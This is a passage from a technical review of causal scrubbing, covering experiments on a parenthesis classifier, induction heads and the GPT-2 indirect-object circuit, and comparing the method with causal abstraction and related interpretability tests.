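Here b is the share of attention that head 0.0 gives to the earlier positions. It depends on i and the length of the string, but not on the parentheses. With this change, the score rose to 84%. The interpretation graph still classifies every string correctly. If a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, the adjusted proportion is above ½ exactly when the original one is. Otherwise, the count test rejects the string anyway.

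The researchers also found that the position after the last parenthesis carries information about that parenthesis, and they added this to the hypothesis. They had initial evidence that head 1.1 recognizes some horizon failures and passes this information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it. This would explain why head 2.0 rejects about half of the strings that fail only the horizon test, although in the hypothesis head 2.1 is responsible for rejecting them. The path through head 1.1 is unimportant under claim 2, and the researchers had not yet added it to the hypothesis.

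### A higher score for the wrong reason

Making claim 3 more specific raised its score from 77% to 84%, even though the change permitted more replacements and so should have lowered the score or left it the same. In the more specific version, the researchers claimed that only the outputs of the first attention layer and the first two MLP layers matter to head 2.1. The test therefore took these three outputs from three different strings and everything else from a fourth. A version that divided head 2.1's input into only two parts scored 81%.

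The misleading signals explain the increase. A sign of imbalance in a string reaches head 2.1 intact when all the terms at a position come from that string, but it is sometimes lost when the terms come from several strings. Scrubbing thus removed a correlation that would have revealed the hypothesis's mistake.

The researchers rejected these gains because a hypothesis that permits separate draws also permits joint ones, so an adversary could ask for joint draws and bring the score back to 77%. The adjusted proportion had also raised the score from 77% to 84%, but by describing head 0.0 more accurately. Because the two hypotheses have the same score, researchers have to examine the replacements to tell which improvement is real.

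Chan and colleagues also reported that their sense of how well they understood the model often didn't match the score, and concluded that their intuitions had been wrong.

### Induction heads in a small language model

The second study, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), examined a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. The researchers found the relevant heads by looking at attention patterns. Two heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, behave like induction heads, and head 0.0 mostly attends to the previous token.

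The researchers wanted text on which induction is often useful. For every pair of neighbouring tokens AB in a collection of web text, they compared two simple predictors. One uses only how often B follows A in general. The other also counts the earlier occurrences of A in the same text. If m of these are followed by B and n by something else, its logit for B is

log P(B | A) − log P(not B | A) + β · (m − n)

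where β sets how much weight the earlier occurrences get. If the second predictor had a sufficiently lower average loss after a given token A, that token went on a list. The dataset consists of passages that end in a listed token, whatever comes next. It therefore includes passages where induction gives the wrong answer, so an explanation also has to cover how the model decides when to use it.

The model's loss on this dataset is 0.160, and it rises to 0.213 when the induction heads' outputs come from an unrelated text. The researchers used 0.213, not the loss with shuffled labels, as the 0% point. Their scores therefore measure how much of the induction heads' contribution (only 0.053) a hypothesis preserves, and are not comparable with the scores for the parenthesis classifier.

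The experiments on induction heads also used a simplified form of the method. Each run combined the original text with one other text, and the hypotheses concerned only where the induction heads get their information, not what they compute from it.

### Testing the standard explanation

According to the standard explanation, an induction head's queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, and its keys come from the head that attends to the previous token. The claims about queries, keys and values recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the loss when tested separately, and 35% when tested together. This did not surprise the researchers, and some of the people behind the original work on induction heads guessed the result roughly correctly when asked, which suggests they already knew that the standard explanation left a lot out.

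The researchers then revised the hypothesis:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the usual effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Uses the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unrestricted | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
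| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first revision concerned the other first-layer heads, many of which give part of their attention to the current token and so add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. The induction heads have presumably learned to use these copies. The new hypothesis included this use but took the first-layer attention patterns from the other text. The induction heads could then rely on what these other heads usually add, but not on how their attention varies with the text.

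The second revision allowed queries and keys to use the current token and the two before it. An induction head may respond more strongly when more than one token matches. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for instance, both "The" and "cat" match. The researchers tried several sets of positions, and these three were the smallest set that captured nearly all of the effect.

Saanum (2025) later examined five induction heads in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on texts where the same token has had several different successors. The heads generally used the context before the token to attend to the right successor and ignore the wrong ones. This supports the idea that context matters, which is one part of the explanation, but Saanum did not use causal scrubbing, so the study gives no score for the whole explanation.

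The third revision raised the score to 91% by removing restrictions. It left the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token unchanged, which made the hypothesis less specific. The fourth revision treated those three heads as if they attended only to the current token, applied this assumption to the queries, and restored the earlier restrictions on the keys. The score fell to 86%, which Redwood Research gave as its main result. The researchers accepted the lower score because the hypothesis was more specific about what the first layer does.

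An appendix adds a fifth revision. The previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. For example, the "ve" in "I've" attends to "I" rather than to the apostrophe. The researchers divided positions into typical and atypical ones, using a short list of quotation marks and common words, and allowed attention patterns to be swapped only within each group. This raised the score to 89%, although they acknowledged that the division was crude and partly wrong.

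In every row of the table, the score for all three claims together is within two percentage points of the product of the separate scores. For the standard explanation, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36%, and the measured score is 35%. An induction head needs a suitable query, key and value at the same time, so it makes sense that errors compound. By this rule, three claims that each score a fairly good 80% would together recover only about half the loss.

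The 86% score also has two limits. The researchers report lower scores when they include all tokens instead of only the listed ones. Because the nodes of the interpretation graph don't specify any computation, the test supports the claim that queries and keys depend on the last three tokens, but not that the heads compare those tokens for matches. A head that used the same tokens in some other way could get the same score.

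### The Mary and John circuit

Variengien, a co-author of the original study of indirect object identification, later used causal scrubbing to test the circuit from that study in GPT-2 small. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same template but different names. The score was again the scrubbed model's gap between the logits of the two names, as a percentage of the original model's gap.

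The first test kept the circuit's heads and the connections between them, separated into queries, keys and values at particular positions. It left the MLP layers unrestricted, as Wang and colleagues had. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the gap. A second test also restricted the paths through the MLP layers, and the scrubbed model kept only 22%. With mean ablation, the circuit had scored 87%.

Variengien gave two reasons for the difference between 87% and 50%. Resampling did more damage than mean ablation here, and causal scrubbing tests paths instead of whole heads. Under mean ablation, the heads that copy the name receive the correct output of every other head in the circuit, including heads that shouldn't affect them directly. Scrubbing preserves only the connections in the diagram.

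Results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. With 100 sentences, a standard deviation of 57 points gives the average a standard error of about 6, so its difference from 87% is far too large to be chance. But the variation suggests that the circuit describes the model much better on some sentences than on others. Variengien suspected that different names trigger different mechanisms.

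He still thought the circuit was one of the best small sets of paths to explain the behaviour, but concluded that many other paths matter and that nobody can yet describe them briefly. The results lowered his opinion of the explanation but did not make him doubt the paper's main claims. Shlegeris was harsher in a later review of causal scrubbing, calling the results "mediocre". Replacements from the same template keep the sentence's structure, so unrelated text might have lowered the scores further.

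### Smaller successes

Causal scrubbing has given better results on very small models. In reply to Shlegeris's review, another researcher reported using their own version of the method to check explanations of networks trained on modular arithmetic (adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by a fixed number). Earlier work had found that such a network relies on a few frequencies. The researcher said the explanation held up "quite well" but gave no figures.

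The same reply mentions two interpretability challenges set by Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher. Two people who worked on them in 2023 used tests in the style of causal scrubbing to confirm their solutions. These examples show that the method doesn't reject every explanation of a trained network. But a task with a compact mathematical solution is much easier to explain than a task involving ordinary language, where a model may combine many partial rules.

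All of these scrubbing results come from small models, the largest being GPT-2 small, and most date from 2022 and 2023. There appears to be no published score from a full causal-scrubbing test on a larger or newer language model, so the existing scores, high or low, don't establish how well researchers could explain a current model.

### What a middling score means

A few months after the original studies, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing wrote that their biggest regret about the project was thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. They said the explanations of induction and the parenthesis classifier had scored "like 20% and 50%", but "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

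These figures are well below the published ones, and the comment doesn't explain why. They may come from other versions of the tests. The induction result is lower when the hypothesis is scored on all tokens, and the parenthesis scores are lower when measured from a constant guess instead of shuffled labels. With the constant guess as the baseline, claim 1 recovers 47% instead of 93%, and the three claims together fall to −114%. The figures also resemble Variengien's 50% and 22%, but those are for a different task. None of these explanations is confirmed.

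Whatever their source, the lower figures illustrate the problem, because the same scrubbed loss can look very good or very bad depending on which loss counts as 0%. Even the 93% for claim 1 looks less impressive when compared with the original model's performance. Scrubbing raises the loss a thousandfold, from 0.0003 to 0.30, and the error rate from about one string in 10,000 to about one in 11.

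A reviewer of the work on indirect object identification raised a similar concern about language models. Suppose random guessing on a task gives a loss of 10, a model achieves 2.1, and an explanation preserves enough to achieve 2.6. The explanation recovers 94% of the loss. But a model a hundred or a thousand times smaller might also achieve 2.6. If so, the missing 6% could include everything that distinguishes the large model from the small one, which may be what a safety researcher wants to understand.

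A member of the Redwood team still considered the full parenthesis hypothesis meaningful, although it does worse than a constant guess. They expected a simple adjustment to the scrubbed model's confidence to make it much better than a constant guess. The published accuracy gives this some support. If the scrubbed model gave each answer with 82% confidence, matching its accuracy, its loss would be 0.47, compared with 0.57 for the constant guess. A reader replied that people would need a lot of persuading to care about results worse than a constant guess.

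The adjustment shows that the hypothesis is partly right, but the gain over a constant is modest, and the adjusted model is still wrong on nearly one string in five. The 72% figure does not mean that researchers understand 72% of the classifier.

The researcher who regretted misreading the scores suggested treating the explanations as partially correct. The researcher would have been inclined to accept an explanation as basically right if it had scored around 95%. Since the scores were lower, the researcher thought the explanations might already be good enough for work on AI alignment, or might be too incomplete to be useful.

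The Redwood team proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them. Researchers could use causal scrubbing scores to guide the search for an explanation, then check whether it helps them fool the model with constructed inputs or tell apart two mechanisms that produce the same answer. For the parenthesis classifier, the team suggested that a more exact description of head 0.0, whose attention is uneven, could help predict which strings the model will get wrong, but it had not tested the idea.

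## How causal scrubbing relates to causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing is related to causal abstraction, an older theory of when one causal model faithfully simplifies another. Researchers have used causal abstraction to study weather patterns, human brains and neural networks. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces its use on language models to 2020, when Geiger and others applied an early version to sentences involving negation. They then extended the theory, building on a 2019 proposal by Beckers and Halpern.

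*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) examines how causal scrubbing and causal abstraction differ and when they lead to different conclusions about a hypothesis. The two can be compared because a computational graph is also a causal model, and replacing an activation is an intervention on it. Garriga-Alonso had also helped develop causal scrubbing.

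### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose a researcher has a model graph G, an interpretation graph I and a translation τ that turns activations in G into values in I. There are two ways to find out what an intervention does. The researcher can intervene on G, run it and translate the resulting activations. Or they can translate the intervention, apply it to I and run I. I is a causal abstraction of G if both routes give the same result for every intervention i:

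τ(activations of G under i) = values of I under τ(i)

The two sides have to agree at every node of I, not only at the output. If an intervention changes a node of G that has no counterpart in I, the translation ignores the change, so the change must not affect anything described by I. The translation also has to leave the output unchanged. Otherwise a researcher could translate every output to the same value, and an explanation could pass without explaining anything.

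Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. It has three neurons:

- Y1 is x1 − x2, or 0 if that is negative.
- Y2 is x2 − x1, or 0 if that is negative.
- Y3 is x1 + x2.

The output is half the sum of the three. For the input (1, 5), the neurons give 0, 4 and 6, so the output is 5.

One interpretation is that the network adds the gap between the numbers to their sum and halves the result. Y1 and Y2 together represent the gap, which the translation computes by adding them. Suppose the researcher runs the network on (1, 5) but sets Y1 and Y2 to their values on (7, 4), which are 3 and 0. The network outputs (3 + 0 + 6)/2 = 4.5. Setting the gap to 3 in the interpretation also gives (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. The results would match for any other values of Y1 and Y2 too.

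Another interpretation is that the network computes which number is larger and then outputs that number. This gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. But after the same intervention, x1 is the larger number under this interpretation and the output should be 1, while the network still outputs 4.5. The interpretation omits the size of the gap, which the network uses. Geiger and colleagues present an interpretation like this one as an abstraction of the network, but the two routes agree only if the researcher changes nothing except the inputs.

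### Swapping activations in both graphs

Researchers seldom know the translation, because it would have to specify how the network encodes every value. Geiger's group introduced interchange interventions to get around this. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a base input, some nodes of G to change, and a source input for each of them.
2. Run G on the base input, but give each chosen node the activation it has on its source input.
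3. Do the same in I, with the same inputs and the matching nodes.
4. Compare the two outputs.

The source inputs determine matching interventions in both graphs, so nobody has to write down τ. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of randomly chosen interventions after which the two graphs give exactly the same output. Researchers can also use the average distance between the outputs.

We can calculate this score for the earlier network, in which P passes on the bit a, Q is 1 only when b is 1 and a is 0, and M is 1 if P or Q is 1. The mistaken hypothesis is that Q represents b. If the base input is (0, 0) and Q gets its activation from (1, 1), the network outputs 0, because Q is 0 on (1, 1). The interpretation outputs 1, because b becomes 1. Their outputs differ whenever a is 0 in the base input and the source is (1, 1), which has probability ½ × ¼ = ⅛. The outputs also differ with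 probability ⅛ if we replace P instead, or replace both nodes from separate sources, so the accuracy is 87.5%.

The 87.5% accuracy is higher than the 67% of the loss that this hypothesis recovers only because the two scales have different zero points. Two independent answers that each equal 1 with probability 75% would agree 62.5% of the time. If we rescale accuracy so that 62.5% becomes 0% and 100% stays at 100%, 87.5% becomes 67%.

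The interchange test is weaker than the commuting condition because it compares only the outputs. If I has a single node between input and output, an accuracy of 100% implies that I is a causal abstraction. Jenner and colleagues point out that this doesn't hold when I has several intermediate nodes, because their values could be wrong without affecting the output.

The interpretation I gives a correct answer for every intervention, so researchers can also use the test as a training target. In distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues include in their theory, an optimizer rotates the axes of an activation vector until swapping different parts of the vector has the same effect as swapping different nodes of I. In interchange intervention training, researchers keep I fixed and train the network to match it.

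### What causal scrubbing does differently

Causal scrubbing also swaps activations between inputs, but it never intervenes on I. It makes only swaps that leave the values in I unchanged, then checks whether the network still performs as well as before. The outputs of I and G can therefore be of different kinds, such as a yes-or-no answer for I and a loss for G.

This also means causal scrubbing tests only whether permitted swaps are harmless. Interchange interventions include swaps that should change the output, which a reader of Redwood Research's post had asked for. For example, in the network that computes a OR b, replacing b with 1 on the input (0, 0) should change the output of both graphs from 0 to 1. The claim that everything matters passes causal scrubbing because it permits no swaps, but it fails the interchange test because its last node only stores what it receives instead of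 computing the network's answer.

A commenter on the comparison who had used causal scrubbing did not consider this restriction fundamental. They thought the method could be extended to other swaps but that nobody had written this up yet. They thought it mattered more that causal scrubbing specifies which interventions to make, and in what proportions. The interchange test leaves that choice open. With 100 inputs and ten nodes that can each keep their own activation or take one from any input, there are about 10²² possible interventions. Jenner and colleagues thought a fairly small random sample was probably enough, but were not sure how much it would miss.

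The methods also differ in when they take averages. Causal scrubbing compares the average result before and after the swaps, while the interchange test compares the graphs on each intervention. The false hypotheses in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* passed because only the averages were compared. In one example, the model's sum of four numbers is always 2 too high, and the researcher thinks the model ignores the last number, which is 1 or −1. This hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. But even if the researcher adds 2 to the interpretation's output, it always differs from the network's by 1, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 0%.

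### Does treeification make the test stricter?

So far, causal scrubbing has been the more lenient test. Jenner and colleagues pointed out that it is stricter in one respect, because treeification lets it use a different input for each path. They expected this to expose some false hypotheses that pass other tests, but gave no example.

We can build one on the graph in which A feeds into B and C, B feeds into C and D, and C feeds into D. Each input consists of a number p and a bit q. D adds up the copies of p that reach it along the three paths, so the output should be 3p. But D also adds

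(q3 − q2) · (q2 − q1)

where q1 is the copy of q that arrives through B alone, q2 the copy that arrives through B and then C, and q3 the copy that arrives through C alone. In an ordinary run the three copies are equal and the extra term is zero. The hypothesis is that only p matters.

No interchange intervention in the ordinary graph can contradict this hypothesis. If the researcher replaces C's activation, q2 and q3 come from the same source input, so the first factor is zero. If they leave C alone, C and D both receive the same activation from B, so q1 equals q2 and the second factor is zero. The hypothesis therefore has 100% accuracy. Causal scrubbing instead draws the three copies from three inputs with the same p. If q is a fair coin flip that doesn't depend on p, q2 differs from both q1 and q3 in a quarter of runs, and the output in those runs is 1 too low. This raises the scrubbed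 loss, so the hypothesis no longer gets a perfect score.

The commenter who had used causal scrubbing called treeification more expressive rather than stricter, and someone replied in agreement that it allows more precise hypotheses. But in the p and q example, both tests use the same hypothesis, so the extra strictness comes entirely from the additional combinations of inputs.

Causal abstraction can also produce those combinations. Geiger and colleagues define recursive interchange interventions, in which the replacement activation may itself come from a run with replacements. A researcher could compute C with B taken from another input, save the result, and insert it into a run where D receives B from a third input. This reproduces what causal scrubbing does in the example, without a treeified graph. Jenner thinks that the methods' components could be combined in other ways too, and that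 the existing combinations are largely historical accidents.

### Changing one node at a time

The early Stanford papers changed only one node of the interpretation at a time, and Jenner and colleagues show how a false explanation can survive this. In their example, five nodes of a network all check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the output is the majority verdict. According to the false interpretation, the nodes do different jobs:

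- Two nodes check only whether the number is at least 5.
- Two nodes check only whether it is at most 10.
- One node checks both.
- The output is "true" if at least four of the five nodes give "true".

Changing one node never changes the network's output, because the other four still form a majority. Nor does it change the interpretation's output. If the base input is 7, the other four nodes give "true", which is enough. If the base input is below 5 or above 10, at least two of the unchanged nodes give "false", so at most three can give "true". The two graphs therefore agree after any change to a single node, and the false interpretation scores 100%.

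Changing two nodes makes the network and the interpretation disagree. If the base input is 7 and both of the supposed "at least 5" nodes get their activations from the input 1, three of the network's nodes still give "true". That is a majority, so the network outputs "true". The interpretation requires four "true" nodes and has only three, so it outputs "false".

Causal scrubbing rejects the interpretation too. Suppose the inputs 1, 7 and 18 are equally common, so the network outputs "true" a third of the time. The scrubbed network never outputs "true" for 1 or 18. For 7, the first two nodes can use activations from 7 or 18, and the next two can use activations from 1 or 7, so each of these four nodes gives "true" half the time. The fifth must use 7, so it always gives "true". The majority is then "true" if at least two of the first four nodes give "true", which happens in 11 of 16 cases.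 The scrubbed network therefore outputs "true" in ⅓ × 11/16 = 11/48 of runs, or 23% instead of 33%.

Later versions of the interchange test, which allow several changes at once, also reject this interpretation. Trained networks contain redundancy too, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, so the problem is not confined to artificial examples.

### Checking each step separately

Jenner had earlier proposed a third test, called locally consistent abstractions. It uses an explicit translation τ, but checks only one step of the computation at a time. Let X be a node of I, let f be the function that computes it from its parents, and let g be the function that computes the matching node of G. Then the condition is

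f(τ(activations of the parents)) = τ(g(activations of the parents))

The left side translates the parents' activations and takes one step in I. The right side takes one step in G and translates the result. This requirement is much the same as the component equivalence axiom that Palumbo and colleagues used for their 2-SAT solver. The researcher doesn't have to supply τ, because an optimizer can search for one. The hypothesis passes if at least one translation works and leaves the output unchanged.

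Because this test compares intermediate values, it can detect mechanisms that exist only in the explanation. Suppose a network outputs 0 for every text, and a researcher claims that one of its nodes counts the verbs and that the output ignores the count. The interchange test and causal scrubbing both accept this explanation, since no swap can change an output that is always 0. The local test requires a translation from the node's activation to the number of verbs, so the hypothesis fails if the activation doesn't contain that information. Jenner and colleagues suggest that a preference for simple explanations might also eliminate invented mechanisms, but they don't know whether it would eliminate all of them.

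The local test has the opposite weakness with duplicated mechanisms. Suppose a network makes two copies of a number z and outputs their average, and the interpretation includes only one copy. In an ordinary run both copies equal z, so the included copy predicts the output perfectly and the interpretation passes the local test. An interchange intervention that replaces this copy with z* changes the network's output to the average of z and z*, while the interpretation gives z*. Causal scrubbing resamples the missing copy instead, which also makes the output the average of two different numbers. With squared error, the hypothesis then recovers 75% of the loss.

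The local test can avoid this mistake if the researcher takes each parent's activation from a different input. The two copies then differ, so the included copy no longer predicts their average. Jenner and colleagues consider both versions legitimate.

Separate inputs don't help if a node is constant on the dataset but could take another value. Suppose every input consists of two equal numbers, u and v. A node X checks that they match, and the network outputs u if they do and an error code if they don't. The researcher claims that X is constant and the network simply outputs u. In an interchange intervention, the researcher can take v from another input. X then detects a mismatch and the network outputs the error code, while the interpretation still gives u.

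The local test can also produce a mismatch at X, but it only translates this value and never passes it on to the output node. The translation can map "match" and "mismatch" to the same constant. To check the output node, the test takes X's activation from a real input, where the numbers always match.

The result of causal scrubbing depends on how the researcher writes the hypothesis. If the hypothesis treats X as unimportant, the algorithm computes X from a single random input, so the numbers match and the hypothesis passes. If the interpretation I instead includes X as a constant that depends on u but not on v, the algorithm draws v separately, and the hypothesis fails.

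Local and global tests also differ in how they count errors that build up over many steps. Jenner and colleagues imagine a network that uses 64-bit numbers to simulate a double pendulum, a chaotic system, and an interpretation that does the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Rounding to 32 bits causes a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per step. The local test starts each step afresh and adds up the separate errors, so after 24 steps the total is at most about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. But if errors double at every step, an initial error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ grows to about the size of the quantity itself after 24 steps. The interchange test and causal scrubbing measure the final output, so the interpretation would appear completely wrong on both.

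Most people would say the 32-bit program explains the network almost perfectly, so the local test gives the more sensible answer here. But a researcher who wants to predict where the pendulum will be after an hour would find the interpretation useless.

The local test also takes little compute, because the amount needed grows only in proportion to the size of the two graphs. Finding the translation can be much harder. If a node of G holds an encrypted version of the input and the matching node of I holds the input itself, the translation has to break the encryption. Even in ordinary cases, an optimizer may fail to find a translation that exists, and the test will then reject a correct hypothesis.

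### Can the tests be ranked?

A 2024 review of mechanistic interpretability arranges these methods in a hierarchy. It puts full causal abstraction first as the strictest, then locally consistent abstractions, and lists causal scrubbing as the most permissive. The examples in this section don't fit that order:

| False or incomplete hypothesis | Interchange test | Causal scrubbing | Local test |
|---|---|---|---|
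| Every node stores everything it receives | fails | passes | fails |
| The model ignores the last number in a sum | fails | passes | fails |
| A node counts verbs, but the output ignores it | passes | passes | fails |
| There is one copy of z instead of two | fails | fails | passes if parents share an input |
| A check that always succeeds is a constant | fails | depends on the hypothesis | passes |
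| Only p matters on all three paths | passes | fails | passes |

Causal scrubbing accepts two hypotheses that both other tests reject, which may be why the review describes it as permissive. But it rejects the claim about p, which both others accept, and it can reject the missing copy of z when the local test accepts it. Each of the three tests is stricter than another in some case. This agrees with Jenner and colleagues, who concluded that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. They had not written out a counterexample for every pair.

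The review has a stronger case for ranking full causal abstraction at the top. Jenner and colleagues found that any causal abstraction also passes the local and interchange tests. They doubted that every causal abstraction would pass causal scrubbing, because treeification produces activations that might not occur in the other tests.

Whether this can happen depends on which interventions the commuting condition covers. If the condition holds for every value a node could have, it also holds for each step of the computation. Each scrubbed activation then translates to the value I gives on the reference input, and the output can't change, however many inputs the algorithm mixes. So an exact causal abstraction in this unrestricted sense always passes causal scrubbing. But no experiment can try every possible value. If a researcher checks the condition only with ordinary swaps, the claim about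 p passes that check but still fails causal scrubbing.

Jenner was not convinced that researchers should want the strictest test. A stricter test makes acceptable explanations harder to find, and may make them larger because they have to cover more of the network. Whether an explanation must include a second copy of z depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher who plans to edit the activations needs to know about the second copy, since changing only one copy has half the expected effect. Someone who only wants to know what the network does on ordinary inputs might not need to know about it. Jenner hoped that strictness would help explanations remain valid on new kinds of data, but thought the evidence for this was poor.

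A strict test can even defeat the purpose of an explanation. In mechanistic anomaly detection, a researcher explains a network's behaviour on normal inputs and raises an alarm when the explanation fails on a new input. If the test requires the explanation to include a mechanism active only on abnormal inputs, the explanation will cover those inputs too, so the researcher will not raise an alarm.

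### Causal scrubbing as a model with three variables

Geiger and colleagues argue that causal abstraction can serve as a common language for interpretability methods, including causal scrubbing. They don't treat the interpretation graph I as the abstraction of the network. Causal scrubbing uses I only to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on it, so no intervention on the network corresponds to one on I.

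Instead, they use a much simpler high-level model with three variables:

X → Y ← Z

X is the network's input and Y is its output. Z is 0 if the network ran normally and 1 if someone intervened on it. Y is the network's normal output on X when Z is 0, and the behaviour that should survive the intervention when Z is 1. To translate a run of the network into this model, the researcher copies the input and output, and sets Z to 0 only if every activation matches what the network would have computed from that input without intervention.

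The same model describes ordinary circuit tests, in which researchers ablate everything outside a circuit. Causal scrubbing fits the model less well because it also replaces activations inside the circuit, so it intervenes on every connection in the network.

The commuting condition then requires only that scrubbing preserve the behaviour. This rarely holds exactly, so Geiger and colleagues use a graded version. It needs a measure of similarity between the two routes' results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. In causal scrubbing, the algorithm generates the interventions at random.

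This formalization places causal scrubbing inside the theory of causal abstraction, but it puts almost everything specific to a hypothesis into the probability distribution over swaps. In the network with P and Q, the mistaken claim that Q represents b and the correct account of Q have the same three-variable model and differ only in which swaps the algorithm is likely to make. In this formalization, then, a perfect score establishes that those swaps preserve the network's behaviour, but not that I is a causal abstraction of the network.

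### Where the formal version departs from the original

Geiger and colleagues' algorithm differs slightly from the one Redwood Research published because it maps between the graphs in the opposite direction. Geiger and colleagues assign nodes of G to nodes of I, and several nodes of G can share the same node of I. Redwood Research assigns one node of G to each node of I, so a researcher using its definition must first merge those nodes of G or duplicate the node of I.

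The two versions differ more in how they treat unimportant nodes. In Redwood Research's version, a node's unimportant parents share one random input. Geiger and colleagues' algorithm draws a new random input for each connection, then continues upstream and does the same for every connection into an unimportant node.

Suppose an unimportant node subtracts one copy of a digit from another, so that it always gives 0. In Redwood Research's version, both copies come from the same input, so the node still gives 0. In the formal version, they come from different inputs, and if the digits are equally common, the result is 3.3 away from 0 on average. If a later node adds this result to the answer, a hypothesis that passes Redwood Research's test will fail the formal one. The formal version therefore lacks one of the main advantages Redwood Research claimed for resampling, that a replacement activation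 is one the network normally produces.

As written, the formal algorithm also draws replacements from all possible inputs, not from a dataset. This makes little difference when the input is two bits, because the dataset contains every possible input. For a language model, most possible inputs are meaningless strings of tokens, and the activations they produce may be quite unlike those on real text.

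Finally, Geiger and colleagues check whether the output of each run matches exactly, then average the results, whereas Redwood Research compares average losses. Exact matching prevents errors in different runs from cancelling out. In the example of the sum that is always 2 too high, scrubbing the last number leaves the output unchanged in only half the runs, so the false hypothesis scores 50% under exact matching instead of 100%.

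But exact matching is suitable only for discrete outputs, such as class labels. The probabilities from a language model would almost never match exactly, even under a very good hypothesis. Exact matching also ignores confidence, so a wrong answer counts the same whether the network is confident or not. This is why the hypothesis with all three claims about the parenthesis classifier scores about 82% by exact matching but recovers 72% of the loss. The 82% is based on the accuracy that Redwood Research reported, which is almost the same as the share of matching answers because the classifier is right on 99.99% of random strings.

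## How the method was received and what was built on it

Neel Nanda, who now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was among the first to comment on Redwood Research's post. He welcomed causal scrubbing as an attempt to make the field more rigorous. He particularly liked the idea that some inputs are equivalent under a hypothesis, and that a researcher can then ask which ones are equivalent at each component. But he worried that the method "sets the bar too high for something being a legit circuit".

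### Is the bar too high?

Shlegeris answered this concern in the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. He argued that causal scrubbing only derives a strong prediction from the researcher's hypothesis. If the prediction fails, he could not see how the hypothesis could be true, though he was unsure how much a middling score should count against it. He regretted that Redwood had presented the method as a test of hypotheses rather than as a way to derive a prediction that researchers can compare with the truth.

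This reply works for a hypothesis as Redwood defines it, because everything the hypothesis leaves out counts as unimportant. But researchers often mean less when they say they have found a circuit. "This is an induction head" could mean that continuing repeated patterns accounts for nearly everything useful the head does, which a low score would contradict. It could also mean only that the head contains a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns, and a low score is compatible with that.

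In the written dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), Greenblatt, Nanda, Shlegeris and colleagues discussed how well the induction hypothesis explains induction heads. A sceptical participant claimed that induction heads do not exist, if the term means heads that the hypothesis explains well, and guessed that strict induction might be less than 1% of an explanation. Nanda thought this was far too low and asked how much of the loss a model would recover if code for strict induction replaced the heads. On that measure, the estimate rose to 10–20%.

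Nanda replied that Elhage and colleagues had found one induction-like term in the heads' weights but had not shown that the heads do nothing else. He still saw the heads as evidence that networks have understandable structure, since he could imagine everything inside a model being a mess.

The participants had a similar exchange about a neuron that activates on French text. A sceptic pointed out that a model may have many such neurons, which presumably don't all do the same job. If a researcher predicted the neuron's activation from whether a text is French and subtracted the prediction from the real activation, the residual would probably still contain much of what the model uses. Causal scrubbing tests whether it does when a researcher rewrites the activation as the prediction plus the residual. Nanda agreed that the neuron probably has a more specific role than detecting French.

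### Why Redwood Research changed course

In 2022, Redwood Research expected causal scrubbing to be a big part of its future interpretability work. Within months it gave up interpretability research altogether. It has since concentrated on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm.

In his later review, Shlegeris called causal scrubbing a "solid intellectual contribution" and said its measure of how much an explanation covers was still by far the most reasonable one available. But he thought its main contribution was negative results, which showed that the accepted explanations of induction heads and of the Mary and John task scored worse than many people would have expected. These results led Redwood to stop researching interpretability. He was glad of that and wished the group had never started.

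Shlegeris went on to argue that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy examples or is likely to, so he saw little point in measuring how faithful explanations are. Thomas Kwa, another commenter, asked whether this pessimism also applied to circuits without labels, where researchers identify the parts that do a task but don't say what each one represents. The person who replied had no strong opinion and thought the answer would depend on the model's architecture and on how small the circuit had to be.

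Shlegeris suggested three reasons why few people had built on causal scrubbing:

- The algorithm is moderately annoying to implement.
- It makes researchers' explanations look bad, so they have little incentive to get it working.
- The field isn't very focused on checking whether its explanations are faithful, and Redwood had not persuaded many people that a low score reveals an important fault.

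The comments partly support the first reason. A member of the team initially advised readers to write their own version because Redwood's software would be more trouble than it was worth. But one reader wrote a limited version in a weekend, and Redwood later released its code and training material. Implementing the method was therefore an obstacle, but it would not have stopped a motivated group for years.

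The second reason seems more important. A researcher who had reported that a circuit preserved 87% of a model's performance had little to gain from a test that might lower the figure to 50%, as happened with the Mary and John circuit. The commenter who had checked explanations of modular arithmetic agreed that low scores had discouraged people, but objected that Shlegeris had overlooked real uses, including those tests on small models and Jenner's continuing research on related methods. Shlegeris accepted that there had been some uses.

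The experiments can't establish his broader conclusion. Redwood tested a few explanations of small models over a short period, and their low scores don't rule out better explanations. The scores do show that explanations experts found convincing were substantially incomplete.

### How much must an explanation cover?

Greenblatt argued in the dialogue that an explanation of a large language model would need to recover about 99% of its performance. On his scale, 0% is the loss of a very simple predictor that uses only the frequencies of single tokens or pairs. By his rough estimate, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text would correspond to a model no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovered 90% might then cover none of the abilities that make the large model dangerous.

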